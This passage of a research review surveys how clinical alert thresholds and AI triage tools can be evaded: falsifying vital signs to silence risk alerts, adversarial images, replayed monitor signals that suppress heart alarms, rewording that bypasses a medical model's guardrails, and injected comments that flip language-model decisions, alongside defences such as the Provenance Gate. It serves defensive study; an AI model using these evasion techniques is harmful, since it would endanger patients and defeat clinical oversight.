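| With both | 2 breaths and 0.5 lower | 8 breaths and 2.0 lower |

The change needed in a single input is the margin divided by that input's weight. Patient A's margin is 0.6 and each breath adds 0.15, so a nurse who records 24 breaths instead of 28 lowers the estimated risk to 26.9% and stops the alert. Patient B is four times as far from the threshold, so any single input would have to change four times as much. The nurse would have to record 18 breaths instead of 34, or the laboratory would have to report zero lactate, which doesn't occur in a living person.

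Which change to patient A's inputs is smallest depends on how size is measured. Altering one number takes the least work at the bedside, but if patients typically differ by about 5 breaths and 1 mmol/L, splitting the change between the two inputs keeps the record closer to the truth overall. Researchers who attack images usually limit how much any one pixel can change, while those who attack records usually try to alter few entries.

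An image has so many inputs that tiny changes add up. Suppose a model reads 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01. Changing every pixel's brightness by 0.01 in the right direction would move the log-odds by 1, which is more than patient A's margin. No viewer would notice the change.

In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so the attacker cannot divide by a fixed weight. Instead, the attacker calculates how a tiny change in each input would affect the score, moves every input a small step in the direction that shifts the score as intended, and repeats until the output changes or the total change reaches a set limit. Security researchers call any such change to a trained model's input an evasion attack, even when it triggers a false alert, so their term is broader than evasion as defined above.

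*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) points out that a slight adjustment of the threshold defeats an attack that only just crosses it. If the hospital lowers the threshold from 27% to 25%, patient A's falsified record triggers the alert again, and the nurse would have to take off one more breath to silence it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that this defence produces more false positives, which here would come from honest records with a risk between 25% and 27%.

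### What the attacker has to know

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and normally the threshold too. To isolate the effect of knowing the threshold, suppose the nurse knows the invented formula but knows only that the threshold is between 20% and 30%. To be safe, the nurse has to get patient A's risk below 20%, which means changing the recorded breathing rate by 7 breaths. A nurse who knows the exact threshold has to change it by only 4, which makes the resulting record easier to believe.

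How useful the threshold is to a black-box attacker depends on what the tool displays. If it shows the risk after each entry, the attacker can learn the weights by trial and error and knows from the threshold when to stop. If it shows only whether there is an alert, the figure of 27% is almost useless, because the attacker can't see how close they are and has to search for the crossing point by repeated queries. An attacker who sees no output gains even less, since the number doesn't reveal which inputs matter. But when the threshold applies directly to a measurement, as with an alarm for a heart rate below 40, the published number gives the attacker most of the rule.

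An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data and attack that. Success depends on how closely the substitute matches the original, and *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) warns that an input which barely fools the substitute may only rarely fool the real classifier. The attacker therefore has to push the input further than just past the threshold, which makes knowing the threshold's exact position less useful.

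In *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) think that clinicians usually have only black-box access and that patients generally can't query the model at all. Many of the laboratory attacks assume considerably more access.

### Image classifiers in 2018

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked three of their own image classifiers. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, another detected a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The classifiers resembled leading published systems but were not in use at any clinic.

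The team tried two kinds of attack. One made faint changes across the whole image, and the other added a visible patch designed by computer to work on any image. As a control, the team added patches made from real images that the model had classified with great confidence. The table gives the share of images that each model then classified correctly.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
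| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The control rules out the possibility that the attacks worked only because covering part of any picture confuses a model. Ordinary patches did some damage, especially to the skin classifier, but the designed patches did far more.

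The attacker in these "black-box" results knew more than the term suggests. Finlayson and colleagues built each black-box attack on a second model with the same architecture as the target, then transferred it to the target. The attacker never queried the target but knew its architecture. The researchers defended this assumption by noting that most successful medical classifiers at the time used one of a handful of standard networks, so an attacker could often guess which one.

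The experiments used no clinical decision threshold, but one would have made little difference against these attacks. In the white-box attacks, the models ranked every diseased image below every healthy one, so no threshold could have separated them correctly. The black-box attacks almost completely reversed the ranking too. Adjusting a threshold slightly helps against an attacker who moves an image's score just past it, but not against one who can move the score as far as they like.

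It is less certain that the changes are plausible in a clinic. The team judged the faint changes invisible to the eye but reported no test with doctors. The patches were plainly visible, so they would work only where nobody looks at the image. The faint attack also requires someone to alter the digital file, which could be detected using a fingerprint of the file computed and stored by the camera. This check would not detect a patch placed in front of the lens.

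*SCAR* (2025), a study of attacks on heart tracings, argues against the emphasis on invisible noise because a cardiologist would recognise such noise as non-biological jitter and filter it out. Its attack instead gives a healthy tracing the shape of a real disease. The argument is strong for tracings that a specialist reads, but much weaker for a tool that decides alone. For chest X-rays, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that classifiers remain vulnerable in comparative tests, even after training on attacked images. It treats anatomical coherence as central to whether an altered image is still clinically valid.

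### Which laboratory values flip a prediction

Security researchers have studied risk scores much less than image diagnosis, although published thresholds are most common in risk scores. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 41.1% of the security studies concerned image diagnosis and 2% concerned predicting disease risk.

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a neural network that predicted death in hospital. They wanted to find the measurements where an error would matter most, so that staff could check them. They trained the network on 37,559 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each record was a grid of 19 measurements (six vital signs and 13 laboratory tests) over 48 hours. The white-box attack penalised the total size of the changes so that most of the grid stayed the same.

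Changing 3% of the grid (about 27 of 912 entries) was enough to produce a prediction of death for more than half of the patients who the model had correctly predicted would live. No entry changed by more than 15% of the measurement's range. Turning a prediction of death into one of survival was harder, which is mildly reassuring because that error would hide a dying patient from staff.

The measurements that mattered most depended on the direction:

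- **From survival to death:** sodium, carbon dioxide in the blood, bicarbonate, glucose and creatinine (a marker of kidney function).
- **From death to survival:** creatinine, sodium, lactate, bicarbonate and blood acidity.

Sun and colleagues ranked the measurements by multiplying how often the attack altered each one by the largest change it made, then adding up the results over the 48 hours. A high rank therefore shows that the attack relied heavily on a measurement, but not that a tiny error in it is enough to flip the prediction.

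All ten places went to laboratory tests. Breathing rate, which a nurse could easily misrecord, came eleventh in both directions. An analyser usually produces the laboratory results, so a nurse has little chance to alter them. The changes that worked best on this model were thus among the hardest for a person at the bedside to make. A nurse trying to game the model would care about a change's effect relative to its difficulty, which the ranking doesn't measure.

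The altered records weren't always plausible. Sun and colleagues placed no strict medical constraints on the attack. In the patients they show, overstating sodium about eight hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, while overstating it at the last hour could push it towards predicting death. An attacker who exploited both would leave a record in which sodium swings for no medical reason. Hospitals also don't run most blood tests every hour, and the researchers filled the gaps in the grid with averages, so the attack probably changed some values for which there was no test result to falsify.

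No hospital was using the model. The attack stopped once the model predicted the other outcome, so the threshold was the model's default, not one a hospital had chosen. The results do confirm that margin matters, because patients with less certain predictions needed smaller changes.

### Changing codes under medical constraints

Diagnoses and prescriptions enter a record as codes, so an attacker has to add, remove or replace a whole code rather than alter one slightly. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) made such changes to the records read by four neural-network models that predict how long patients have until an acute kidney injury. They trained the models on the records of about 70,000 patients from a university medical centre and used those of another 3,549 for the attack.

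Their attack is black-box. It submits a patient's record, tries out possible changes, and gives each a score that combines the effect on the prediction with how similar the record remains. Three rules keep the changes medically sensible:

- A new code must belong to the same small group in the official classification as a code already in the record.
- The two codes must often occur together in real patients. This excludes swaps such as type 1 for type 2 diabetes, which sit side by side in the classification but almost never in one person.
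- The whole altered record must keep a similarity of at least 0.90 to the original, as measured by another neural network.

For the main result, the team measured the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the attack, the four models scored between 0.62 and 0.71. After it, all four scored below 0.09, so they placed the less urgent patient first in more than nine pairs out of ten. Random code changes lowered the scores less, to between 0.33 and 0.64.

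These figures assume an unusually powerful attacker, who could edit every record in the group and used the patients' true outcomes to decide whom to move up or down. Someone gaming the system for one patient could do much less. In the published example, the attack shortened a single patient's predicted time from 6.0 to 4.3, when the true value was 6.9. That change could move the patient above someone else on a ranked watch list. There was no decision threshold for the attack to cross, and nobody had deployed the models.

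The example also shows how loosely "medically sensible" can be defined. The attack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes, and the altered record still scored 0.96 on the similarity measure. A human coder comparing the two versions would surely notice that a quarter of the record had changed. The diagnosis the attack added most often, in 12.4% of cases, was a heart attack. That code may fit statistically with a patient's other heart codes, but a reader would expect to find blood tests, a heart tracing and treatment alongside it.

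*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) tests attacks on survey answers, which patients control more directly. It ran six standard attack methods at seven strengths against a research model that predicts mortality from 50 answers. All 42 combinations produced altered answers that satisfied the paper's medical constraints. This may mean that believable attacks are easy, or that the constraints are loose.

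Studies in this field often constrain attacks loosely. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on tabular data, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which inputs an attacker can change. It also cites work in which up to 99% of the samples from generative models broke feasibility rules. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the altered records could exist.

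### Silencing a heart alarm

Attacks on bedside monitors are the most relevant to published thresholds, because the monitors' alarms depend on simple limits that anyone can look up. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) describes two aims for an intruder on a hospital network: to keep falsified readings below the alert threshold so that a real alarm never sounds, or to cause so many false alarms that staff stop trusting the monitor.

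*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) provides a way to measure both outcomes. It draws on recordings from a 2015 competition on false alarms in intensive care, using the 627 that contain both an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity, and a pulse signal from a light sensor on the skin. Each recording lasts about five minutes and includes an alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm. Experts had judged 231 of these alarms true and 396 false.

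The imagined attacker sits between the sensor and the central monitoring station and can read and alter signals on the way. In the weakest setting, the attacker controls either the ECG or the pulse signal. In the next, they control both but alter each separately. In the strongest, they alter both consistently, so that the two still agree.

They used three main types of change:

- **Replay** replaces part of the signal with an older stretch from the same patient or another one.
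- **False data injection** adds a disturbance that stays within a plausible range for that signal.
- **Spoofing** puts the signal outside that range.

In the strongest setting, the attacker could also stretch or compress both signals by 5% to 35%, to imitate a slower or faster heart.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins inserted the attacks themselves, kept the original of every altered ten-second window, and ran the same alarm rule on both versions. If only the original raised an alarm, the attack had suppressed it, and if only the altered version did, the attack had created it. This comparison is the benchmark's main strength, because it measures an attack's effect on the decision and not just on the signal. A recording of a real attack would show only the falsified signal, so nobody could tell whether an alarm would have sounded without the attack.

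The alarm rule uses limits from the 2015 competition. It raises an alarm when it finds no heartbeat for 4 seconds, a heart rate below 40 for five beats in a row, or above 140 for seventeen beats in a row. Two reference monitors apply the rule, and neither is a commercial product. One uses only the ECG, and the other, the fused monitor, raises an alarm only when the ECG and the pulse signal agree.

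Hospitals have good reason to want agreement between signals, since as many as 86% of alarms in intensive care can be false. In recordings where the bedside monitor had falsely reported a very slow heart rate, the ECG-only monitor also gave a false alarm in 42% of cases, and the fused monitor in none. But the fused monitor caught 56% of the true alarms for a slow heart rate, compared with 85% for the ECG-only monitor, and only 20% of the true alarms for a fast heart rate, compared with 82%.

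Requiring agreement also changes what an attacker can do, as the results for the fused monitor show.

| Signals altered and type of change | True alarms suppressed | False alarms created |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse only, replay | 38% | 0.6% |
| ECG only, replay | 26% | 0.2% |
| Both, separate replays | 36% | 0.5% |
| Both, joint replay | 48% | 0.7% |
| Both, altered heart rate | 24% | 3.1% |
| Both, consistent spoofing | 28% | 37% |

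The fused monitor sounds an alarm only when both signals agree, which protects staff from false alarms. An attacker who controls either signal alone can therefore hardly ever create an alarm, but can often suppress a true one. Replaying two seconds of old pulse signal suppressed 38% of the alarms, while the ECG-only monitor, which ignores the pulse, was unaffected. Any tool that needs two conditions before it escalates a case has the same weakness, including one that people fill in by hand.

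Joint replay suppressed the most alarms, and the study's six learned attack detectors did little better than chance at telling replayed windows from clean ones. Both replayed signals were genuine recordings and matched each other, so little in them looked wrong. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested detection on windows from before the alarm and suppression on windows from after it, so the two results cover the same type of attack but different windows.

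The 48% figure is based on very few cases. Only 47 windows from true-alarm recordings raised a fused alarm in their original form. Each apparently appeared in two replayed versions, one using data from the same patient and one using data from another. The figure is therefore consistent with 45 suppressed alarms out of 94. Up to three windows could come from one recording, so the 47 may come from as few as 16 recordings. Even if all 47 were independent, a rough 95% range would be 34% to 62%, and the real uncertainty is wider. Joint replay and pulse-only replay differ by only 9 alarms out of 94, which is too few to show that coordination helps.

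The windows also extend past the original bedside alarm. The figure therefore describes parts of emergencies that had already set off an alarm, not patients whose emergencies went unnoticed.

The alarm's time requirements provided some protection. Brief spikes were hard to detect, but they suppressed only 2% to 17% of fused alarms, because changing one beat seldom affects a rule that counts five or seventeen beats. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins suggest countering replay with evidence from outside the signal, such as cryptographic proof of which device sent it and when. They also note that real attacks of this kind are uncommon.

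Two other recent papers on sensors, *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) and *ROAST* (2026), study research models that help patients with diabetes decide on insulin doses. The attacker in *ROAST* can alter readings on their way to the patient's phone, and keeps them within the range possible for a living person while trying to cause a wrong prediction and an unnecessary dose. In the system described in *Learning from the Good Ones*, the patient has to approve the dose before the pump delivers it, so a patient with reason to doubt the number can still refuse.

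*ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack on an experimental ECG monitor that adjusts its decisions as doctors confirm earlier diagnoses. The attacker can alter the monitor's later decisions by changing only the order in which it receives genuine cases. Checking each reading for plausibility would not reveal the attack.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these medical studies compares attackers who know the threshold with attackers who don't. IoMT-SecAlarmBench comes closest, because its alarm limits are real and public, but its attacks don't use them. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins fixed every attack in advance. To get above the limit of 40 beats a minute, an attacker has to raise a heart rate reading of 39 by about 3%, but a reading of 30 by a third. The benchmark applied the same set of changes to both. An attacker who knew the limit could choose the smallest change that works for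 each patient, so the published results may understate what such an attacker could do.

Research on malicious software offers some indirect evidence. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) sets out five levels of attacker knowledge for Android malware and notes that attackers who know more need to change less. But the levels concern details of the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of knowing the threshold. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) found that even a slight change in a malware detector's threshold could make evasion much harder or easier, but this doesn't show whether knowing the threshold helps attackers.

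Moving the threshold is also a less practical defence in medicine than in malware detection. One malware detector's developers could move its threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 with hardly any loss of accuracy, because nearly every file scored close to 0 or 1. The scores of patients with and without a condition overlap far more, so lowering an alert threshold to resist evasion would cause many more false alarms, as in the sepsis simulation by Chan and colleagues.

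A direct test would give two attackers the same access and the same limit on changes, but tell only one of them the threshold. Researchers could compare how many alerts each attacker stopped, how much they had to alter and how many queries they needed. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins have released their code and plan to add attackers who adapt to the system, so their benchmark would be a sensible place to run this test.

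## Experiments on language-model tools that escalate cases

If a heart alarm has a published limit of 40 beats a minute, an attacker knows what reading to aim for. A tool that reads free text, such as a chatbot that advises people how soon to see a doctor, often has no such number. It still has an effective threshold, the point at which a slightly worse case gets a different answer, but people can find it only by watching what the tool does. Of the language-model tools in this section, one is a consumer product, one is a hospital design that nobody has built, and the rest are models tested in the laboratory.

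### How free text triggers an escalation

The simplest method is a fixed numerical rule, in which software compares a number from the record with a cut-off, regardless of what the language model has written. This rule has the same weakness as the paper NEWS2 chart, where misrecording the respiratory rate by one breath per minute can change the clinical response.

Another method is a classifier that scores each message for danger and triggers a response when the score is high enough. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages* describes one for crisis chat services, where a high-risk message can wait behind less urgent ones if staff answer in order of arrival. A classifier has a numerical threshold, but like Sadanandan's 0.47, it is of little use to someone without the model.

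Developers can also give the language model a written instruction to send people to emergency care when they need it. The threshold then depends on how the model interprets the instruction, how the patient describes the problem and the answer format the tool requires. Updating the model can move the threshold even if nobody edits the instruction.

Thresholds of this kind can shift between runs. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* tested an older version of ChatGPT by having it sort the same 150 messages from patients to kidney specialists twice. It got 140 right each time, but the number of non-urgent messages it sorted correctly fell from 49 to 46 out of 50, while the number of emergencies it sorted correctly rose from 46 to 49. That looks like a slightly lower threshold for urgency on the second run, although a difference of three messages could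 easily be chance.

When a tool's answers to the same case vary, its threshold is harder to locate, because a person can't find it by repeatedly halving the range. The variation also helps anyone who can start again. If a tool gave the answer somebody wanted in 3 of 10 attempts, three independent attempts would produce it at least once about 66% of the time.

### A published rule for surgical agents

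*An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of six software agents, each run by a language model, that would follow heart and lung patients from before surgery to rehabilitation. The paper presents only a design, so it provides no evidence about how such a system behaves. It is useful here because it describes its escalation rule in unusual detail.

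The agents can disagree. One might request an urgent echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) while another objects that few slots are left. A coordinating agent then compares priority scores and follows four stages:

1. If the scores differ by more than 0.05, the higher-priority request goes ahead automatically.
2. If they differ by less, the coordinating agent's language model weighs both sides against medical evidence and proposes an answer.
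3. If that agent's confidence is still below 0.75 after two rounds of reasoning, a clinician decides.
4. Conflicts about discharge, anaesthesia or surgical protocol always go to a clinician.

A separate rule sends the case to a clinician if the scores are still within 0.01 of each other after the model's reasoning. The rule doesn't cover a difference of exactly 0.05.

The score is a weighted sum of five components, each between 0 and 1:

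*priority = 0.40 × acuity + 0.15 × time since last assessment + 0.20 × complications + 0.15 × surgical phase + 0.10 × trend in risk*

Acuity is the sum of 0.5 times the predicted risk of deterioration in the next six hours, 0.3 times the NEWS2 score divided by 20, and 0.2 times a surgical risk score divided by 100. Because acuity has a weight of 0.40 in the priority, one NEWS2 point adds 0.40 × 0.3 ÷ 20, or 0.006, to the priority.

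Suppose two patients need the last echocardiogram slot. Both are on a ward on the second day after surgery, staff last assessed them three hours ago, and their predicted risks are stable.

| (Invented patients) | Patient A, true record | Patient A, one NEWS2 point added | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour risk | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| NEWS2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Surgical risk score | 5 | 5 | 5 |
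| Complications | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Priority** | **0.359** | **0.365** | **0.313** |
| Lead over patient B | 0.046 | 0.052 | |
| Route | Language model, then perhaps a clinician | Automatic | |

Recording 25 breaths a minute instead of 24 would add that point. Patient A is ahead with or without it and might have got the scan anyway. But the false point removes the review, which is evasion if the review would have ended with a clinician.

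Other inputs have larger effects. On a ward, another 48 minutes since the last assessment adds 0.02. Each complication in the record adds between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on its severity, so a single entry can turn a tie into an automatic decision. The score can also change abruptly without any wrongdoing. At 24 hours after surgery, the phase component falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which lowers the total by 0.045.

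The published formula is also ambiguous. In one scenario, a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.42 to 0.71 over two prediction cycles, and the trend adds 0.0145 to the priority. But the paper's definition rescales the trend so that a rise of more than 0.15 per cycle counts as 1. If that scale is linear, the trend would add nearly 0.10. The two readings differ by more than the 0.05 that decides the route, so a hospital would have to choose one before it could predict which conflicts would reach a person.

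Pylarinou and colleagues do consider attacks. Their threat model has four parts:

- **Instructions hidden in free-text fields.** The system filters the text and blocks any action outside an agent's permitted list.
- **False outputs from the agents' tools.** It rejects numbers outside the plausible range for a living patient.
- **Agents exceeding their permissions.** It blocks the attempt and logs it.
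- **One agent manipulating another through the shared record.** A clinician must sign before an agent writes to the record.

None of these safeguards covers the extra NEWS2 point. A score of 6 is plausible, contains no instructions, and comes from a nurse's reading rather than an agent. The design also checks for sudden jumps in predicted risk without matching changes in vital signs, but one point is too small to stand out. The permanent log would help an investigator only if somebody already doubted the reading. A better safeguard would be to recalculate the score with each hand-entered value moved by one step and send the case to a person if that changed the route.

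The confidence threshold is fixed at 0.75, but it is applied to the language model's own rating of its reasoning, so it is less definite than it looks. Pylarinou and colleagues acknowledge that this rating is not a calibrated probability and that language models tend to be overconfident. They plan to calibrate the rating on data from 94 patients and to recalibrate it whenever the model changes.

### ChatGPT Health under ordinary wording

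OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included test results and examination findings. They ran each version under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it repeated someone else's mistaken view of the illness.

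The tool had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently set the correct level using clinical guidelines. They accepted only one level in half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels in the other half.

In the paper's main result, the tool gave too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). Those responses came from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The team also tested four textbook emergencies separately. The paper's supplement gives the results for each scenario.

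| Emergency | Too low, with test results | Too low, without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six scenarios, the tool gave too low a level in 33 of 192 responses (17%), 28 of them in the asthma scenario. The test is therefore good evidence that the tool could consistently miss an emergency, but weak evidence of how often it misses emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the tool recognises classic presentations and fails when the urgency depends on how an illness will develop.

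The results also roughly show where the effective threshold was. When the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours, the tool chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. But it didn't apply a fixed cut-off to the medical facts. Given the same test results for ketoacidosis, it sent the patient to the emergency department in 11 of 16 responses.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (2026), a reply to the study, objects that the test resembled an exam. The prompt required a single letter and a confidence figure, even if the tool would normally ask questions first. The objection is reasonable because a single letter leaves out conditional advice. One of the ketoacidosis responses that counted as too low also included advice to seek emergency care sooner if vomiting persisted. But the format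 can't be the whole explanation, because the tool handled all 128 textbook emergencies correctly in the same format.

The study also looked at a crisis banner that links to the American suicide helpline. It used seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to one version and none of the 16 responses to the other, although the danger was the same.

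The banner was clearly unreliable, but the data don't show that it was less likely to appear when the danger was greater. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe its pattern as inverted relative to risk. According to calculations from the supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) for the three scenarios in the highest risk group and in 25 of 128 (20%) for the rest. The main text includes a patient drinking at night among those three scenarios, while the supplement has a sleep-deprived new parent instead. The banner never appeared for either of them, so the totals are the same both ways.

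The tool ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and the tests took three days. The figures apply to the product as it was in January 2026 and may not apply to it now.

### Inconsistency is not evasion

The ChatGPT Health study used messages fixed in advance and didn't adjust them in response to the tool's answers, and nobody was trying to fool the tool. Someone trying to avoid escalation would look for a wording that works, so a failure rate under ordinary wording doesn't show how often they would succeed.

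In the study condition closest to manipulation, the patient repeats a friend's false reassurance or false alarm. In cases where two levels were acceptable, these statements raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper's odds ratio of 11.7 is larger than this fourfold increase because it compares responses within the same vignette. Of the 32 shifts with such a statement, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

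There was no sign that the statements made the tool miss serious illness. In clear urgent and emergency cases, the tool gave too low a level in 20 of 112 responses without a statement and in 15 of 112 with one. But the statements included both reassurance and alarm, so opposite effects may have partly cancelled out, and a test of evasion would have to measure the effects of reassurance and alarm separately.

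Newer chatbots also make mistakes when questions are worded normally. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on 50 responses per chatbot to high-risk questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are much lower than 51.6%, but the questions and methods were different, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots have improved. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the best of three chatbots gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases.

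Evidence on deliberate attacks comes mostly from other kinds of tests. Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, found that simple rewording made a small medical model more likely to give answers its documentation prohibits. The model's safeguard against telling people to skip emergency care held up best. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked AI agents in simulated workplaces and found substantial weaknesses in all of them.

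### Changing a decision without changing the facts

It is often hard to tell whether an attack on a free-text tool has caused a mistake. If somebody adds a symptom to a message and the tool raises the urgency, the new answer may be correct for the new message. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, avoid this problem by letting the attacker add comments but no new facts about the case. If the facts and the question stay the same, so does the correct decision, and any change from it is an error.

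The experiments tested typed decision models, which are language models that return only a probability, a choice from a list or a score, so that other software can act on the answer directly. The main target was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. The three benchmarks were non-medical: yes-or-no reading questions, long stories that require a judgement, and film reviews to rate from negative to positive.

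The attack changed 75 of the 216 decisions that Jev had made correctly, or 34.7%. A separate language model checked the added comments and found that 65 of the 75 successful attacks met all the rules, including the ban on new facts. The attack changed 47% to 67% of the correct decisions made by five other models. Wang and colleagues counted a change only if it went past the threshold by at least a tenth of the scale, to exclude small fluctuations near the threshold.

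An earlier attack had a higher raw success rate on Jev, 56.6%, but it added new facts in 99 of its 125 successes, so some of those changed decisions may have been right. Tests of medical AI that count every changed answer as a failure could have the same problem.

Jev was most vulnerable on the long stories, where confirmed attacks changed 59.7% of correct decisions, compared with 17.6% for the yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that explicit thresholds and definitions would leave an attacker less room for argument. If they're right, a precise rule could make a free-text tool harder to game, even though publishing a precise numerical cut-off can make a simple score easier to game.

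The attacker also had more access than most patients would. It could query the model up to 100 times per case and see the probabilities or scores, and it had the correct decision from the start. Successful attacks took 14.3 queries on average. A triage tool that displayed only a category would reveal less after each attempt.

### The Provenance Gate

Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, the Provenance Gate, which filters comments by who wrote them, regardless of content. The software labels each addition to the record as authorised or unauthorised. It then runs the model without the unauthorised additions and uses the resulting decision. If the full record produces a different decision, the gate blocks the change and reports it.

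The software has to repeat the question even when the decision seems unchanged. In a hypothetical referral, for example, a laboratory adds a worrying result and an outsider adds a comment that plays it down.

| What the model reads | Decision |
|---|---|
| Original referral | Routine |
| Referral, laboratory result and outside comment | Routine |
| Referral and laboratory result | **Urgent** |

The answer is "routine" both before and after the additions, so software that checked only for changes would not detect a problem. The gate makes the third query and returns "urgent".

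An authorised source might also reinterpret the rule instead of adding a fact, so the gate's query also asks the model whether any addition changes the rule. If a decision has changed and the model gives "no" a probability below 50%, the case goes to a human reviewer. Cases exactly on a threshold also go to a human reviewer.

When Wang and colleagues replayed the 75 successful attacks on Jev, the gate stopped all of them, and it also stopped all 225 on the other five models. This result is unsurprising, because every attack came from a source labelled as unauthorised and the gate removes all such text. The comparison with four defences that mark the comments or remind the model of its task is more informative. Those defences stopped only 41% to 57% of the attacks on Jev, and when the attacker adapted to them, they reduced the attacker's success rate by only 24% to 38%.

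The team relied on a proof that the gate's output can't depend on text that the deciding query never includes, and didn't run an adaptive attack against the gate. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and that every label is correct. It doesn't cover an outsider who gets unlabelled text into the main record or an authorised person who enters something false, so the nurse who adds a NEWS2 point would get past this defence too.

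The gate needs at most one extra query per decision, and none when there are no authorised additions. A bigger drawback is that it ignores or delays some information. In a small test with 18 records, it held back none of the legitimate changes on Jev, but 45.5% on the smallest model, which often answered questions about rule changes wrongly. With so few records, the true rate for Jev could still be about 15%. The gate also blocks outside comments that point out real mistakes, unless an authorised reviewer takes them up. It doesn't correct the model's own errors either, and Jev got 80 of the 300 benchmark questions wrong before any attack.

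In medicine, the gate would suit a payer's approval tool better than a chatbot for patients. A payer can separate laboratory results from a supplier's arguments for its product and send those arguments to a reviewer. A patient describing chest pain to a chatbot supplies both the facts and the interpretation, often in the same sentence. The gate offers no protection if the software treats the whole message as authorised, but treating it all as unauthorised leaves the software nothing to assess.

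## Statistics from deployed rules with published cut-offs

Laboratory attacks show what could work against a tool, but records from rules that have been in use for years can also show what people have actually done. This section covers hospital payment schemes and early-warning scores. None of these rules uses machine learning, although one of the methods for detecting gaming does.

### The density test

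The distribution of patients' true measurements should not change abruptly at a threshold an administrator chose. If about 150 patients have a value just below the threshold, about 150 should have a value just above it. A density test checks whether the recorded values fit that expectation.

Suppose 300 records lie close to a threshold, with 180 on the side that brings a reward and 120 on the other. An even split would put 150 on each side, and chance would typically shift each count by √(300 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.7 records.

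*z = (180 − 150) / 8.7 ≈ 3.5*

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples. If the true split was even, 150 records belonged on the unrewarded side, and somebody moved about 30 of them, a fifth, to the rewarded side.

The z value measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance, not the amount of gaming. In a million records, a split of 50.5% to 49.5% gives a z of 10, even though only 1% of the records on the unrewarded side have moved.

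An even split is also only an approximation. If 54% of patients belonged on the rewarded side, the expected number would be 162 and z would fall to about 2.1. Analysts can instead estimate the expected number near the threshold by fitting a smooth curve to values further away. The formula also treats the records as independent, but if one nurse made all 300, a single habit could explain the whole gap.

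### Innocent reasons for a pile-up

Rounding and digit preference, the habit of choosing certain final digits such as even ones, can look just like gaming. Jackson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, studied 4.4 million sets of vital signs from four Oxford hospitals. Staff counted breaths by hand, and 62% of the rates they recorded were even. If 300 records of 24 or 25 breaths a minute split the same way, 186 would be 24 and 114 would be 25. That gives a z of 4.2, higher than in the example above, without any gaming.

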